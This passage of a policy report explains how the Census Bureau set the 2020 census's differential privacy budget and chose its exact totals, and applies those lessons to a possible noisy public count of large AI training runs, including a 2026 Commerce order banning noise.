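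Staff reconstructed 308,745,538 records, one for every person in the 2010 count, with block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. Of these, 46 percent matched a real record exactly. Staff then linked the reconstructed records to commercial files that had names but no race or ethnicity. This gave 138 million apparent identifications, and 52 million of them, covering 17 percent of the population, were correct. An outsider could not have told which ones were correct, because only the Bureau had the real records. Even so, the rate of correct identification was several orders of magnitude higher than in earlier studies, and the Bureau decided to replace swapping with differential privacy.

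### The committee's first decision

The Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee (DSEP) set the privacy budget. Its members are all senior career executives, according to the Census Bureau's *New DAS Phase*, so political appointees and outside data users had no vote. Technical staff supplied the evidence, and outside users could comment on trial data.

In September 2019, staff showed the committee what nine values of ε, from 0.01 to 16, would do to the 2010 figures for Virginia. At 0.01, some counties lost half their population and others tripled. The Bureau's Matthew Spence said the age chart for Winchester, a city of about 27,000 people, showed that "basically everyone is 46 and female." At ε = 1, county populations were within 10 percent of the truth. Even at ε = 16, Winchester's counts by single year of age were noticeably wrong.

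The evidence on privacy was thinner. Staff repeated the attack on the noisy data and found that the share of people it correctly identified fell from 17 percent to 8.2 percent at ε = 16. The rate seemed to level off at about 9 percent for higher values. If so, the noise at ε = 16 accounted for only about one percentage point of the drop, and the rest came from other differences between the old data and the new. The committee could see from the curve that privacy was worse at ε = 16 than at 1, but had little basis for judging whether 20 was worse than 16.

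According to the Census Bureau's *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019), the committee's goal was the lowest epsilon that would support users' legitimate needs. On September 12, the committee chose ε = 6 for the first trial, with 4 for tables about people and 2 for tables about housing. It said this choice did not bind it for the 2020 data.

### Demonstration data

The Bureau applied the new system to the 2010 census and published the results as "demonstration data", so that users could compare them with the original 2010 tables. The comparison was imperfect because the original tables contained errors from swapping, and the Bureau could not reveal how large those errors were.

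The first release came out in October 2019. At the workshop that December, users showed that errors were much larger for areas outside the Bureau's main hierarchy of states, counties, tracts (neighborhoods of about 4,000 people), block groups and blocks. Many towns, school districts and American Indian reservations cross the boundaries of that hierarchy. The Bureau spent much of 2020 improving the algorithm. It kept the budget low and roughly constant during that work, so that any gain in accuracy would be due to these improvements.

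| Release | ε for people | ε for housing | Combined ρ | Attacker guesses correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 4.0 | 2.0 | – | – |
| September and November 2020 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 62% |
| April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 1.095 | 77% |
| Final settings, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 2.63 | 87% |

The last column describes an attacker who knows every record but one and must choose between two equally likely versions of it. The percentages are upper limits, calculated from ρ for Gaussian noise, and leave out anything the attacker could learn from exact totals. The 2019 release used a discrete version of Laplace noise, so this calculation does not apply to it.

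The sources disagree about another release, in May 2020. The Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* gives 4.0 and 0.5 for all four of the early releases. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) gives a total of 6 for both October 2019 and May 2020. The memorandum confirms the 6 for October 2019.

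The Bureau switched to Gaussian noise in September 2020 because it produced fewer large errors. From then on, it tracked its privacy budget in ρ and converted it to ε for the public, with δ = 10^−10. The Bureau got the well-known figure of 19.61 by adding two converted values, one for people and one for housing, to allow comparison with its earlier releases. Abowd and colleagues note that adding the two ρ values before converting is more accurate. Their sum is 2.63, which the formula given earlier converts to an ε of 18.2 at the Bureau's δ, or 14.7 at the δ of 10^−6 used for the example series.

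### How the TopDown Algorithm spends the budget

The Bureau's TopDown Algorithm gets its name from the order in which it works, from the whole country down to single blocks. For the redistricting data, the first tables that states use to draw voting districts, it proceeds as follows:

1. It sorts the people in every area into 2,016 categories, which combine type of residence, voting age, Hispanic origin and race.
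2. It adds whole-number Gaussian noise to these detailed counts and to a set of simpler ones, such as total population. Each count has its own share of ρ.
3. It finds the table of whole, non-negative numbers that best fits the noisy counts for the country. It then does the same for the states, which must add up to the national table, and continues down to the blocks.
4. It turns the block tables into a list of artificial people, from which the Bureau's ordinary software produces the published tables.

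The last two steps are post-processing, except that they also use a few exact figures, such as state populations. Working from the top down keeps errors small for large areas, because a county's figures are not just sums of thousands of noisy block counts.

The share of the privacy budget given to county populations determines how much noise is added to them. In the final settings, that share was a ρ of about 0.21. Moving one person's record from one county to another changes two counts by 1 each, so the squared sensitivity Δ² is 2, and the formula ρ = Δ²/(2σ²) gives noise with a standard deviation σ of 2.2 people. Noise of that size moves a count up or down by 1.7 people on average. When Abowd and colleagues ran the final settings on the 2010 data, the average error in a county's population was 1.75 people.

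But post-processing introduces a bias. Because no count can be negative, errors can only raise the count of an empty block, and in the same run truly empty blocks received an average of 2.7 people. Counts in larger blocks fell to compensate. The algorithm also handles people and housing separately, so some published blocks have residents but only vacant homes.

### The redistricting target

By late 2020, the Bureau was satisfied with the algorithm and started to look for the right budget. It based its definition of "accurate enough" on redistricting. The Voting Rights Act prohibits districts that dilute the votes of racial minorities, and lawyers who enforce it need to know whether a minority group makes up most of a district. The Bureau therefore decided that, in at least 95 percent of areas, the algorithm should change the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population by no more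 than five percentage points. This target originally applied to areas of about 500 people or more.

Staff then looked for the smallest budget that met the target, which reverses the usual problem of getting the most accuracy from a fixed budget. They started with the national tables, assumed that all other levels were exact, and tried different values of ρ until they found the lowest that met the target. They repeated this for each level in turn. Then they recombined the levels from the top down, raising the budgets of higher levels whenever noise in a lower one made the results miss the target. Each trial had to run down to the blocks, because towns and other areas outside the hierarchy depend on them. The search took about five months and more than 600 runs.

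Census Bureau staff chose the privacy settings using only 2010 data. If they had adjusted the settings until the 2020 results looked right, the settings would have revealed something about the 2020 records.

The search ended at ρ = 1.095, and the Bureau published demonstration data with that budget in April 2021. The average error in a county's population was about 5 people. The Bureau estimated that ordinary census mistakes, such as missing some residents and counting others twice, had made the average 2010 county figure uncertain by 960 people. For blocks, the gap was much smaller, with an average error of 3 people in the demonstration data and an uncertainty of 6 from ordinary census mistakes.

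The Census Bureau (2021) reported that users still requested better figures on tribal areas, small towns, race and ethnicity, and vacant housing. On June 9, it announced that the committee had approved the final settings, with a combined ρ of 2.63. The Bureau turned down a request for nearly perfect block counts because granting it would have made the system pointless.

The final settings exceeded the redistricting target. Towns and similar places with as few as 200 to 249 people met it, as did block groups with as few as 450 to 499. The target therefore explains only the rise in ρ from 0.19 to 1.095. The further rise to 2.63 came from users with other purposes and no comparable numerical standard. The extra budget also had diminishing returns. When Abowd and colleagues later raised ρ by 10 percent in a test, errors fell by only about 3 percent.

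### Who got the larger budget

The committee also changed how it divided the budget. The table gives the ρ for data about people at each geographic level.

| Level | April 2021 | Final settings |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| States | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| Counties | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Tracts | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Block groups | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Blocks | 0.53 | 0.10 |

The total privacy budget more than doubled from April to the final settings, but the amount given to blocks fell sharply, which made it harder to work out exactly where someone lives. Suppose an attacker knows everything about a person except which of two blocks in the same block group they live in. Only the block tables can help, and the attacker could use them to guess correctly at most 59 percent of the time under the final settings, down from 70 percent in April. Abowd and colleagues also say that location protection improved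 even as the total budget rose, though they don't give these figures.

Most of the large share for states went to splitting each state's population between tribal areas and the rest of the state. The state populations themselves were exact and needed no budget. The splits took almost a third of the budget for people. Without them, counts for reservations would have been much less accurate, because many reservations span several counties.

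Another 21 percent went to the counts in 2,016 categories, according to *Consistency of Data Products and Formal Privacy Methods for the 2020 Census* (2022) by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. The Bureau never intended to publish these counts as tables. It needed them mainly because its software could produce tables only from a list of individual people. JASON asked the Bureau to justify any use of the budget on figures that nobody would see.

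### The later releases

The Bureau conducted the census once but published the results over three years, and each new set of tables revealed more about the same people. When it announced a "global" privacy budget of 19.61 in 2021, it had not yet published most of the tables. JASON called the term "global" potentially misleading.

The largest later release was the Demographic and Housing Characteristics file (DHC) of May 2023, which contains more than 7.5 billion statistics and covers age, family type and home ownership. The committee chose its settings on October 20, 2022. Staff again collected accuracy targets and tried to meet them with the smallest possible budget. *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census Demographic and Housing Characteristics File* (Cumings-Menon, Ashmead and colleagues, 2023) explains that staff took this approach partly because most of the feedback was about data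 quality rather than confidentiality. According to the Census Bureau, the final comment period brought 11 public comments.

| Release | Date | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Redistricting data | August 2021 | 2.63 |
| DHC, people | May 2023 | 4.96 |
| DHC, households | May 2023 | 7.70 |
| Accuracy figures for the DHC | 2023 | 0.70 |
| Detailed DHC-A | September 2023 | 9.89 |
| **Total of these releases** | | **25.9** |

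The Detailed DHC-A counts people in hundreds of racial and ethnic groups. It used a separate algorithm, designed by Haney, Berghel and colleagues (*SafeTab-P*, 2025) to give more detailed tables for larger groups. The Bureau reported a ρ of 19.776 when it released the data. A later proof showed that the privacy guarantee was twice as strong as first stated, so the Census Bureau's *New Papers, Code, and Findings for 2020 Census Data Products* (2024) lowered the reported ρ to 9.888, with no change to the published counts.

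The true total for the census is higher than 25.9 because the Bureau released two more files in 2024. The Detailed DHC-B gives household types and home ownership for detailed racial and ethnic groups, and *SafeTab-H* (2025) describes the algorithm that protects it. The other file links people to the households they live in, and *PHSafe* (Sexton, Berghel and colleagues, 2024) describes the algorithm it uses.

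Even without those two files, the total is about ten times the ρ that the Bureau announced in 2021. It corresponds to an ε of about 75 at the Bureau's δ. In the worst case, the attacker's chance of guessing correctly could now be 99.98 percent, up from at most 87 percent with the redistricting data.

The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) points out that the Bureau never set an overall limit for all the releases, although in theory an agency sets that limit first and then divides it among them. The Bureau did add up the privacy loss from its releases, but the total could not have stopped a release at any point, so its accounts are closer to the odometer described earlier than to a filter.

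### Did so large a budget protect anyone?

Some users thought the noise damaged the data, while others thought the budget was too large for the noise to protect people. Steven Ruggles, a demographer at the University of Minnesota, made both arguments. He and his coauthors criticized the plan in 2019, when many users were calling for more testing, and he later objected that such a high epsilon provides little protection.

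Alabama sued the Commerce Department in 2021, arguing that the noise would give the state false numbers for drawing districts. A three-judge federal court declined to block the method that June, and Alabama dropped the case in September, so the court never ruled on whether any particular epsilon satisfies Title 13.

JASON focused on privacy and calculated how often the best possible attacker could recognize a true fact about someone with a 1 percent false alarm rate. At ε = 0.25, the attacker would succeed at most 1.3 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. At ε = 19.61, that limit is almost 100 percent, and JASON concluded that the formal guarantee leaves "little guaranteed uncertainty". JASON knew that converting ρ to ε exaggerates the risk, but its best alternative calculation still gave 99.7 percent.

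JASON's conclusion is too pessimistic for the redistricting data alone. Because the noise is Gaussian, the limit can be calculated directly from ρ, and it is about 49 percent, which is weak protection but far from none. For all the releases in the table above, the same calculation gives almost 100 percent, so the conclusion does hold for the census as a whole.

These limits are for the worst case, in which the attacker tries to distinguish two records that differ in every respect. Someone who wants to learn one fact, such as a neighbor's race, can use only some of the tables, as with the choice between two blocks, so real attacks would probably do worse than the limits allow. The Bureau had not measured the danger well enough to say how much worse. JASON found that it had not quantified the concrete risks well enough for them to play a part in its decisions.

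The committee therefore had clearer evidence about accuracy than about privacy. It could judge accuracy using a numerical target, hundreds of trial runs and steady complaints. For privacy, it had a theoretical limit that few people could interpret and a simulated attack whose results changed little at high values of ε, so it's not surprising that the budget went up. JASON nevertheless praised the Bureau for its openness and considered the increases a natural response to the problems users had found.

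JASON also recommended leaving block-level data out of the DHC because they create the greatest risk of identification and are not needed for the file's main uses. The Bureau published them anyway, and they make up about 86 percent of the file's statistics. Dropping them might have protected people better than any plausible change in epsilon. The Bureau did follow another recommendation and released the noisy counts from before post-processing, which let researchers separate the effects of the noise from those of post-processing.

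The National Academies' panel supported the aim of stronger protection but found that the Bureau had adopted an untested method very late and without a backup plan. The DHC appeared more than three years after census day, whereas the equivalent file in 2010 took less than a year and a half. The panel also doubted that budgets of this size "provide much actual protection". In its view, the Bureau had raised them to levels previously thought unsafe.

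One of the panel's complaints was about figures on how the Bureau had collected responses in each tract, which it published in 2022 with a small budget of ε = 3. The shares for the three main ways of following up with households that had not responded should have added up to roughly 100 percent, but the totals varied so widely that the panel considered the figures unusable. For small areas, the Bureau had therefore published some figures with too much noise to be useful and others with a formal privacy guarantee too weak to mean much.

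### From a census to a quarterly count

An agency that publishes statistics on large training runs could follow the Bureau in publishing its code and budget, testing different settings in public, and stating an accuracy target before choosing ρ. It would not need anything like the TopDown Algorithm. Britain's Office for National Statistics tested differential privacy on mortality data and, as the National Academies' panel reports, found that a top-down method produced significant bias when counts were small. The Office considered simple independent noise best for a limited set of figures known in advance, and one count per quarter is such a set.

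An agency starting a series on training runs would find it harder to publish demonstration data as the Bureau did. The Bureau could practice on the complete 2010 census, though each demonstration revealed a little more about people who were already in the 2010 tables. A new series has no earlier data, and practicing on the first real filings would use up part of the companies' privacy budget before the series began. The agency could instead practice on invented filings or a public list of models such as Epoch AI's.

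The Bureau's numbers do not suit statistics on training runs either, because its noise was small only relative to the populations it counted. Suppose the agency adopted the redistricting budget of ρ = 2.63 to protect a company that starts one run every quarter for ten years. The noise in each count would have a standard deviation of 2.8 runs, and 95 percent of the counts would fall within about five runs of the truth. The quarterly figures would therefore be poor even with a budget that critics of the census considered far too large.

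Few of the 331 million people in the census had any reason to follow a debate about epsilon, so the Bureau heard mostly from those who wanted accurate data. By contrast, the companies in a compute series would be few, well advised and directly affected, and they would probably argue for more noise at every opportunity. The public would benefit from less noise but would seldom write in.

Finally, a census uses one set of answers from one date, so the Bureau could at least have set a limit for all its releases in advance. A quarterly series keeps receiving new filings, and users could ask for a larger budget every quarter. The Voting Rights Act also, in effect, set an accuracy standard for the share of the largest group in a district, but no law sets one for counts of training runs. The agency would have to choose its own target, and that choice would largely determine how much privacy companies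 have. If it promised to be within two runs of the truth 95 percent of the time, each report would need a ρ of about 0.48 for a company with one run per quarter. Over ten years that comes to about 19, nearly as much as with quarterly renewal, which leaves a company's long-term activity with almost no protection.

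## Totals published without noise

The Census Bureau left some figures, which it calls invariants, out of its privacy accounts because it published them exactly as counted. An agency that counts training runs would also face demands for exact totals, and each total it published exactly would change what its ε means.

### The exact figures in the 2020 census

The committee that set the census's privacy budget also decided which figures would stay exact. It made the decision on November 24, 2020, after waiting for another round of demonstration data, as the U.S. Census Bureau's *Clarification* had announced. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Invariants Set for 2020 Census Data Products* lists three exact totals for the main tables:

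- the population of each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico
- the number of housing units in each block
- the number of group quarters of each type in each block, such as prisons, nursing homes and student dormitories

According to Abowd and colleagues, the committee accepted an exact total only if the Constitution or the running of the census required it. State populations determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives, and the Constitution requires an "actual Enumeration" for that purpose. Only the allocation itself had to be free of noise, but the committee thought exact state populations were the most transparent and practical way to ensure that.

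The two block totals come from the Bureau's address list. Late in each decade, the Bureau asks local governments to check the list. It publishes the number of housing units and group quarters in each block so they can see where addresses may be missing. Adding noise to these totals in the census tables would have contradicted the published counts. The Bureau still added noise to the number of people living at the addresses, so the tables correctly show that a block contains a prison but don't give the exact number of inmates.

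The 2010 census had many more exact totals, mostly as a by-product of swapping. As Abowd and Hawes explain in *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, the Bureau swapped only households with the same number of people and adults. Each block therefore kept its true number of people, adults and households.

The Census Bureau still planned to keep block populations exact in its 2018 test. That year, Simson Garfinkel, John Abowd and Sarah Powazek wrote that the historical reasons for exact totals might no longer fit the Bureau's duty of confidentiality, in a paper that is the first exhibit in the State of Alabama's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Evidentiary Submission* (2021). By September 2019, the Bureau had decided to add noise to block populations, voting-age populations and counts of occupied homes in its demonstration data. Exact totals had helped its simulated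 attackers. Hawes (2020) reports in *Differential Privacy and the 2020 Decennial Census* that the attack on the 2010 tables correctly identified the block, and whether the person was an adult, for every record in the country.

### The request for exact tribal populations

Tribal nations wanted more exact totals than the committee allowed. In a letter to the Census Bureau, the National Congress of American Indians (2021) wrote that federal funding formulas and tribal governments depend on accurate counts, and that a lost count could cost a tribe thousands or even millions of dollars. The Bureau's National Advisory Committee wrote in *NAC Recommendations* (2021) that losing even a few people can significantly affect a community when its funding depends on its population.

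The National Congress of American Indians' *2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System* (2021) describes two proposals that the Census Bureau did not adopt. One would have kept the combined population of all tribal areas in each state exact. The other, from tribal leaders, would have kept the population of each tribal area exact.

Instead, the committee gave tribal areas a separate, larger budget and their own branch in the TopDown Algorithm's hierarchy. The U.S. Census Bureau expected this to make the figures about as accurate as an exact state total would, without weakening the guarantee or making the software unstable. It would also protect residents in states where very few people live in tribal areas.

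On the first proposal, the final settings came close to what tribal nations had asked for. The split of each state's population between tribal areas and the rest of the state received a ρ of about 0.8. By the formula used earlier for counties, the noise added to the combined population of a state's tribal areas has a standard deviation of about 1.1 people, whether the true number is 50 or 50,000. An attacker who knew where everyone else lived could use the noisy figure to guess whether one person lived in a tribal area, but would be right at most 74 percent of the time, compared with always if the figure were exact.

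Individual tribal areas were a harder problem. The National Congress of American Indians checked 617 of them in the April 2021 demonstration data and found that 353 had fewer than 500 residents, too few for the Bureau's original redistricting target to cover. Even with the larger of the two budgets tested that month, the data understated the population of 18 areas by more than a tenth. Two areas, each with fewer than 15 residents, were shown as having none. The committee then raised the budget for state-level data, so the final figures should have been more accurate.

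A larger budget for totals does little to improve the accuracy of detailed tables. News4JAX's *Tribal nations face less accurate more limited 2020 census data* (2023) reported on a Federal Reserve paper, Gregg, Trostle and Liebler's *New 2020 Census Rules Make It Harder to Navigate Native American Data* (2023). According to the news report, accuracy suffered most when tables divided the population by race, age and sex.

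An agency could handle other demands for exact figures in the same way. It would decide how accurate the figure has to be for its purpose, give it enough of the budget to reach that accuracy, and publish the amount used. Other census users could see how much of the budget the tribal split used and object to it, whereas an exact total would have appeared to use none.

### What the guarantee still covers

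Suppose an agency publishes an exact total of 20 training runs for a year. Without one of those runs, the total would have been 19. Publishing 20 is certain with that run and impossible without it, so no finite ε satisfies the definition of differential privacy. Abowd and colleagues describe an exact figure as equivalent to infinite privacy loss, and say that the Bureau's accounts ignore the loss from exact totals.

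In 2018, Garfinkel and his coauthors knew of no well-developed theory of differential privacy with exact totals. Robert Ashmead and other Bureau researchers investigated the effect of the 2020 totals in a 2019 paper. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2026) gives a general definition. The definition groups all possible datasets by their exact totals, and its guarantee compares only datasets within a group. The guarantee has to hold in every group, because the agency should choose its method without relying on what the totals turn out to be.

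In the example, datasets with 20 runs and datasets with 19 are in different groups, so the guarantee doesn't cover whether a particular run took place. It still covers whether the run started in the first quarter or the second, and which of two companies carried it out, because neither affects the annual total.

Publishing an exact annual total also alters the protected change, from removing a run to moving it from one quarter to another. Moving a run changes two quarterly counts by 1 each, whereas removing it changes only one. If each count has noise of 2 runs, moving a run has a ρ of 0.25, compared with 0.125 for removing one. An agency that adds an exact annual total therefore has to recalculate its budget, even if it keeps the quarterly noise the same.

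Bailie and colleagues point out that the original 2006 definition of differential privacy compared only datasets of the same size, so the number of records was always exact. This rarely matters in a census, because one person more or less in the national population reveals nothing in practice. But in a series on training runs, companies want to hide the number of records.

Bailie and colleagues prove that, under the conditional definition, an agency can publish its exact totals with an ε of zero. Publishing anything that the totals do not already imply adds to ε. They also prove that declaring more totals exact never raises the ε of a given method and may lower it. An agency that declared every figure exact could publish all its filings and truthfully report ε = 0.

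### Why swapping can appear more private

Bailie and colleagues use data swapping to show how misleading a comparison of budgets can be. They design a version of swapping that satisfies the conditional definition. It selects each household with probability p and shuffles the locations of the selected households within a group, such as all households in a state. If the largest group has b households, then for ordinary swap rates

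ε = ln(b + 1) − ln(p/(1 − p)).

Shuffling 5 percent of households among the counties of each state gives ε = 19.4, because the largest group is California's 13.5 million households. If the Bureau instead shuffled 5 percent among the blocks of a block group, and only among households of the same size, the largest group would have 4,549 households and ε would be 11.4. The second method has the smaller ε but protects people less in the ordinary sense, because it never moves a household's record out of its block group and keeps far more local figures exact. Its ε is smaller because keeping those figures exact leaves less information to protect.

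The same problem affects comparisons with the 2020 census. Bailie and colleagues calculate that swapping could have produced all the main 2020 tables with an ε between 8.4 and 19.4, depending on the swap rate and the size of the groups. For the methods that the Bureau actually used, they calculate a ρ of 55.4, which corresponds to an ε of about 127 at the Bureau's δ. (They use the ρ that the Bureau first reported for the Detailed DHC-A. The revised figure would lower the total ε to about 110.)

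Bailie and colleagues reject the conclusion, which these numbers alone might suggest, that the Bureau replaced swapping with something much less private. Their swapping method has the advantages of protecting households and having δ = 0, but its guarantee treats many more exact totals as given. If even one of them were left out of the list, the ε for swapping would be infinite. The TopDown Algorithm's guarantee depends on exact totals in the same way, but on only three kinds.

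Comparing the effect of exact totals with that of ε would require evidence from actual attacks. Bailie and colleagues cite Bureau experiments in which swapping half of all households resisted reconstruction about as well as the TopDown Algorithm did. They suggest that going from the 2020 list of exact totals to the 2010 list might therefore be roughly as harmful as raising ε from between 8 and 19 to 53. This comparison is crude and based on one kind of attack, but it does count the privacy loss from exact totals. A company deciding whether to trust a compute series should ask for the list of exact totals before it looks at ε.

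### Exact totals in a quarterly series

Publishing an exact running total every quarter for forty quarters reveals all forty quarterly counts. If the total is 23 after seven quarters and 28 after eight, companies started five runs in the eighth quarter. Adding noise to a separate table of quarterly counts would therefore not protect those counts.

An exact total for the latest four quarters is nearly as bad if the agency updates it every quarter. Each update reveals the difference between the newest quarter's count and the count for the same quarter a year earlier. Over ten years the agency would publish 37 such totals, and anyone who learned the counts for the first three quarters could calculate the counts for the remaining 37 quarters.

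An exact total for each calendar year reveals less, but it also lets readers estimate the quarterly counts more accurately. Suppose the true counts for four quarters are 5, 4, 6 and 5, and the agency publishes each with Gaussian noise of 2 runs. If the noisy counts add up to 23.2 and the exact total is 20, readers know that the four noise values add up to 3.2. Their best simple correction is to subtract a quarter of that, 0.8, from each count.

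| Quarter | True count | Noisy count | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7.1 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 5 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| **Year** | **20** | **23.2** | **20.0** |

The correction made the second quarter's estimate less accurate, but the sum of the four squared errors fell from 10.3 to 7.7. On average, the correction reduces each quarter's squared error by 25%, because it removes the average of the four noise values. If each noise value has variance σ², the remaining variance is σ² − σ²/4. The standard deviation drops from 2 runs to 1.73. With twelve monthly counts, the variance would fall by only one twelfth.

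Readers, including rivals, could improve on the noisy figures by using the fact that counts are whole numbers and never negative. *Bayesian Methods to Improve The Accuracy of Differentially Private Measurements* (2024) describes a statistical model that combines such constraints with the known distribution of the noise. The model gives more precise estimates than the noisy figures and, because it is post-processing, does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

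The gain in accuracy is small compared with the privacy a company loses. Without the exact total, a rival that knows everyone else's runs can estimate the company's annual number only with noise of 4 runs, the combined noise of four quarterly counts. With the exact total, the rival can subtract everyone else's runs and get the company's exact number. The timing of the runs usually stays uncertain, but if the rival finds that the company made four runs and knows that the company has only enough chips to start one per quarter, it also knows that one started in each quarter.

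Companies that know only their own runs can pool their figures to work out a rival's. Suppose five companies made 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 of the year's 20 runs. The first four can add their figures to get 19, subtract that from the published total, and learn that the fifth made one run. The fifth company can't tell that they have done this. A noisy total withstands this attack because differential privacy already assumes a rival who knows every filing but one.

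Companies can also form such a group without meaning to. If four of the five announce their runs for commercial reasons, any reader can work out the fifth company's number. How well an exact total protects a company therefore depends on what its competitors announce, which the company does not control.

### Candidates for exactness

No government has had to decide which figures in a compute report should be exact, so the closest guidance comes from the census and online advertising. Abowd, Kifer and colleagues (2019) note in *Census TopDown* that advertisers on Google must know exactly how many people clicked an advertisement, because they pay by the click. Google has no such reason to give them exact figures on the age or sex of those people. Governments can apply the same test to a compute report by asking whether anyone needs the exact number for a particular purpose.

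An agency could publish the exact number of reporting companies and add noise to the number of runs they make. Readers need the number of companies to judge the rest of the report, since a total from three companies means something different from the same total from thirty. Noise would also make that number useless while only a handful of companies train at this scale. The Census Bureau's treatment of group quarters is a good precedent, since it published the exact number of facilities and added noise to the number of people living in them.

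Publishing an exact count of companies mainly exposes newcomers. If the count rises from six to seven in the quarter when a secretive company finishes its first large cluster, rivals will guess why. The BIS proposal would have required seven quarters of follow-up notices, so a company's departure from the count would have revealed only that it had been inactive for a long time. An agency could limit the risk to newcomers by updating the count once a year.

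**National computing capacity.** An exact figure would help governments compare countries, and outsiders could check it against chip sales. But when one very large data center opens, the increase in the total roughly reveals its capacity. Noise is less harmful here than for counts of runs. If the largest site had a tenth of national capacity and the agency protected one site with ρ = 0.5, the noise would have a standard deviation of 10 percent of the total. An annual figure with that error would still show whether capacity had doubled. To protect a company with a quarter of national capacity at the same ρ, the agency would need a standard deviation of 25 percent, which is much harder to accept.

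Grid planners need more precise figures, but only for electricity. A national electricity total covering roughly 1,400 data centers could be published without noise at much less practical risk than a capacity total dominated by a few AI companies.

Publishing an exact annual count of training runs above a legal threshold would matter most if a law attached consequences to the national total. For example, a law might require a safety review once companies make 25 large runs in a year. If the true count is 24 and the agency adds up four quarterly counts with noise of 2 runs each, the sum will reach 25 by mistake about 40 percent of the time. Companies would have good reason to challenge a review triggered by random noise.

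Even then, the law would require an exact answer only on whether the count had reached 25. The agency could check its confidential filings and publish a yes or no, much as the Constitution strictly required only the allocation of House seats to be exact. That answer would also reveal something, especially to a rival who already knows of 24 runs, but usually far less than an exact total every year. The existing thresholds in California and the European Union apply to individual models rather than a national count, so regulators can enforce them from the filings without publishing any statistics. The legal case for an exact annual count is therefore weak for now.

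If companies have announced six large runs in a quarter and the agency reports three, readers will doubt the whole series. Abowd, Kifer and colleagues describe consistency with public knowledge as a way to keep the public's trust, but show that it can be surprisingly hard to achieve. In their example, a college town has two regions with 98 students each, and only one region has a men's dormitory. A noisy table that puts 99 students in men's dormitories may have the right total for the town, but it cannot be true because the region with the dormitory has only 98 students.

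For a single count, the agency can raise the published figure to six, the number of announced runs, whenever the noisy count is lower. This is post-processing with public information, so it uses none of the privacy budget. It does bias the figure upward, as with the empty blocks in the census. If the six announced runs were the only ones and the noise was Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 runs, the published figure would be too high by 0.8 on average.

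The agency should raise the figure based only on companies' own announcements. If it also used outside estimates, such as those in Epoch AI's dataset, it might confirm a guess that a company had never confirmed. It should not check announcements against the filings it has received before using them, because a correction would reveal what the filings contain.

### A noisy total with a large budget

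An agency that needs a very accurate annual total can give it a large privacy budget of its own instead of publishing it without noise. The table shows the effect of Gaussian noise on one annual count. A rival who knows about all other runs guesses either whether one particular run took place or whether a company made four runs that year or none. Without the published total, either guess would be right half the time.

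| Noise in the annual total (runs) | ρ for one run | Rounded total exactly right | Rival right about one run | Rival right about four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 20% | 60% | 84% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 38% | 69% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 68% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 5.6 | 90% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| None (exact) | Infinite | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Adding noise of one run to the total is probably the best compromise. After rounding, the total is within one of the truth 87 percent of the time, and a single run still has some protection even if all the other companies pool their figures. The noisy total also improves the quarterly counts almost as much as an exact one would. If readers combine it with four quarterly counts that have noise of 2 runs, the error in each quarter falls to 1.75 runs, compared with 1.73 for an exact total.

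The last column shows how little this protects a company that trains often. Bailie and colleagues observe that publishing a figure with a very large budget is practically the same as publishing it exactly, and noise of one run is already close to that for a company with four runs a year. The company does get an honest account of its privacy loss. Its ρ is 8 for each annual total, or 80 over ten years, which the agency has to add to the loss from the quarterly counts. An exact total would reveal slightly more, but the published budget would not include that loss.

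Census users have come to accept small errors in important totals. For a city of 2,500 people, noise changed the population by between −5 and +6 in 90 percent of cases, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding Disclosure Avoidance-Related Variability in the 2020 Census Redistricting Data* (2022). That is an error of about 0.2 percent. An error of one training run in a total of 20 is 5 percent, so an agency would have to explain the noise much more prominently than the Bureau did, ideally by printing a range next to every total.

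## Who could set epsilon for compute reports, and the 2026 federal ban on noise

Since June 4, 2026, an order from the Secretary of Commerce has barred two US statistical agencies from adding noise to any new figure they publish, at any epsilon. The ban reduces the number of agencies that could publish a differentially private count of training runs, and it shows how quickly a department can overrule the people who choose its agencies' methods.

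### What the order bans

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (Department Administrative Order 216-26, 2026) bans noise in all statistical products from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). Both agencies must now prefer "coarsening", which means rounding figures, grouping them or giving ranges. They may leave out a figure only as a last resort, when a law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would largely defeat the product's accuracy or usefulness.

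The order does not mention differential privacy but rules it out, because differential privacy requires randomness. Like an exact total, a rounded figure involves no randomness, so it has no finite ε.

The order defines noise infusion as modifying a dataset by adding random values to certain entries. An agency that adds noise only to a total and leaves the filings unchanged could argue that this definition doesn't cover its method. The argument would probably fail inside the department, because the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* interprets the ban broadly enough to count even record swapping and synthetic data as noise.

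The ban does not affect products that were already public, such as the 2020 census tables. Bureau employees may still use other methods in working papers if they add a disclaimer. The Bureau will also keep adding noise to employment statistics that use state unemployment insurance records where its agreements with the states require it, until it updates those agreements. Any conflicting statute or regulation overrides the order, so Congress could require a noisy series.

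### Which compute series the ban would affect

If the Census Bureau or BEA surveyed AI companies to produce a public count of large training runs, it could round, group or withhold the count, but could not add noise to it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which proposed quarterly notices of large training runs in 2024, also belongs to the Commerce Department. But the order names only the Census Bureau and BEA, so BIS could still publish a noisy count, though the Secretary could extend the ban to BIS with another order. The Energy Information Administration (EIA) is safer from a ban because it belongs to the Department of Energy, and it could add noise to the results of its planned data center survey without asking the Commerce Department.

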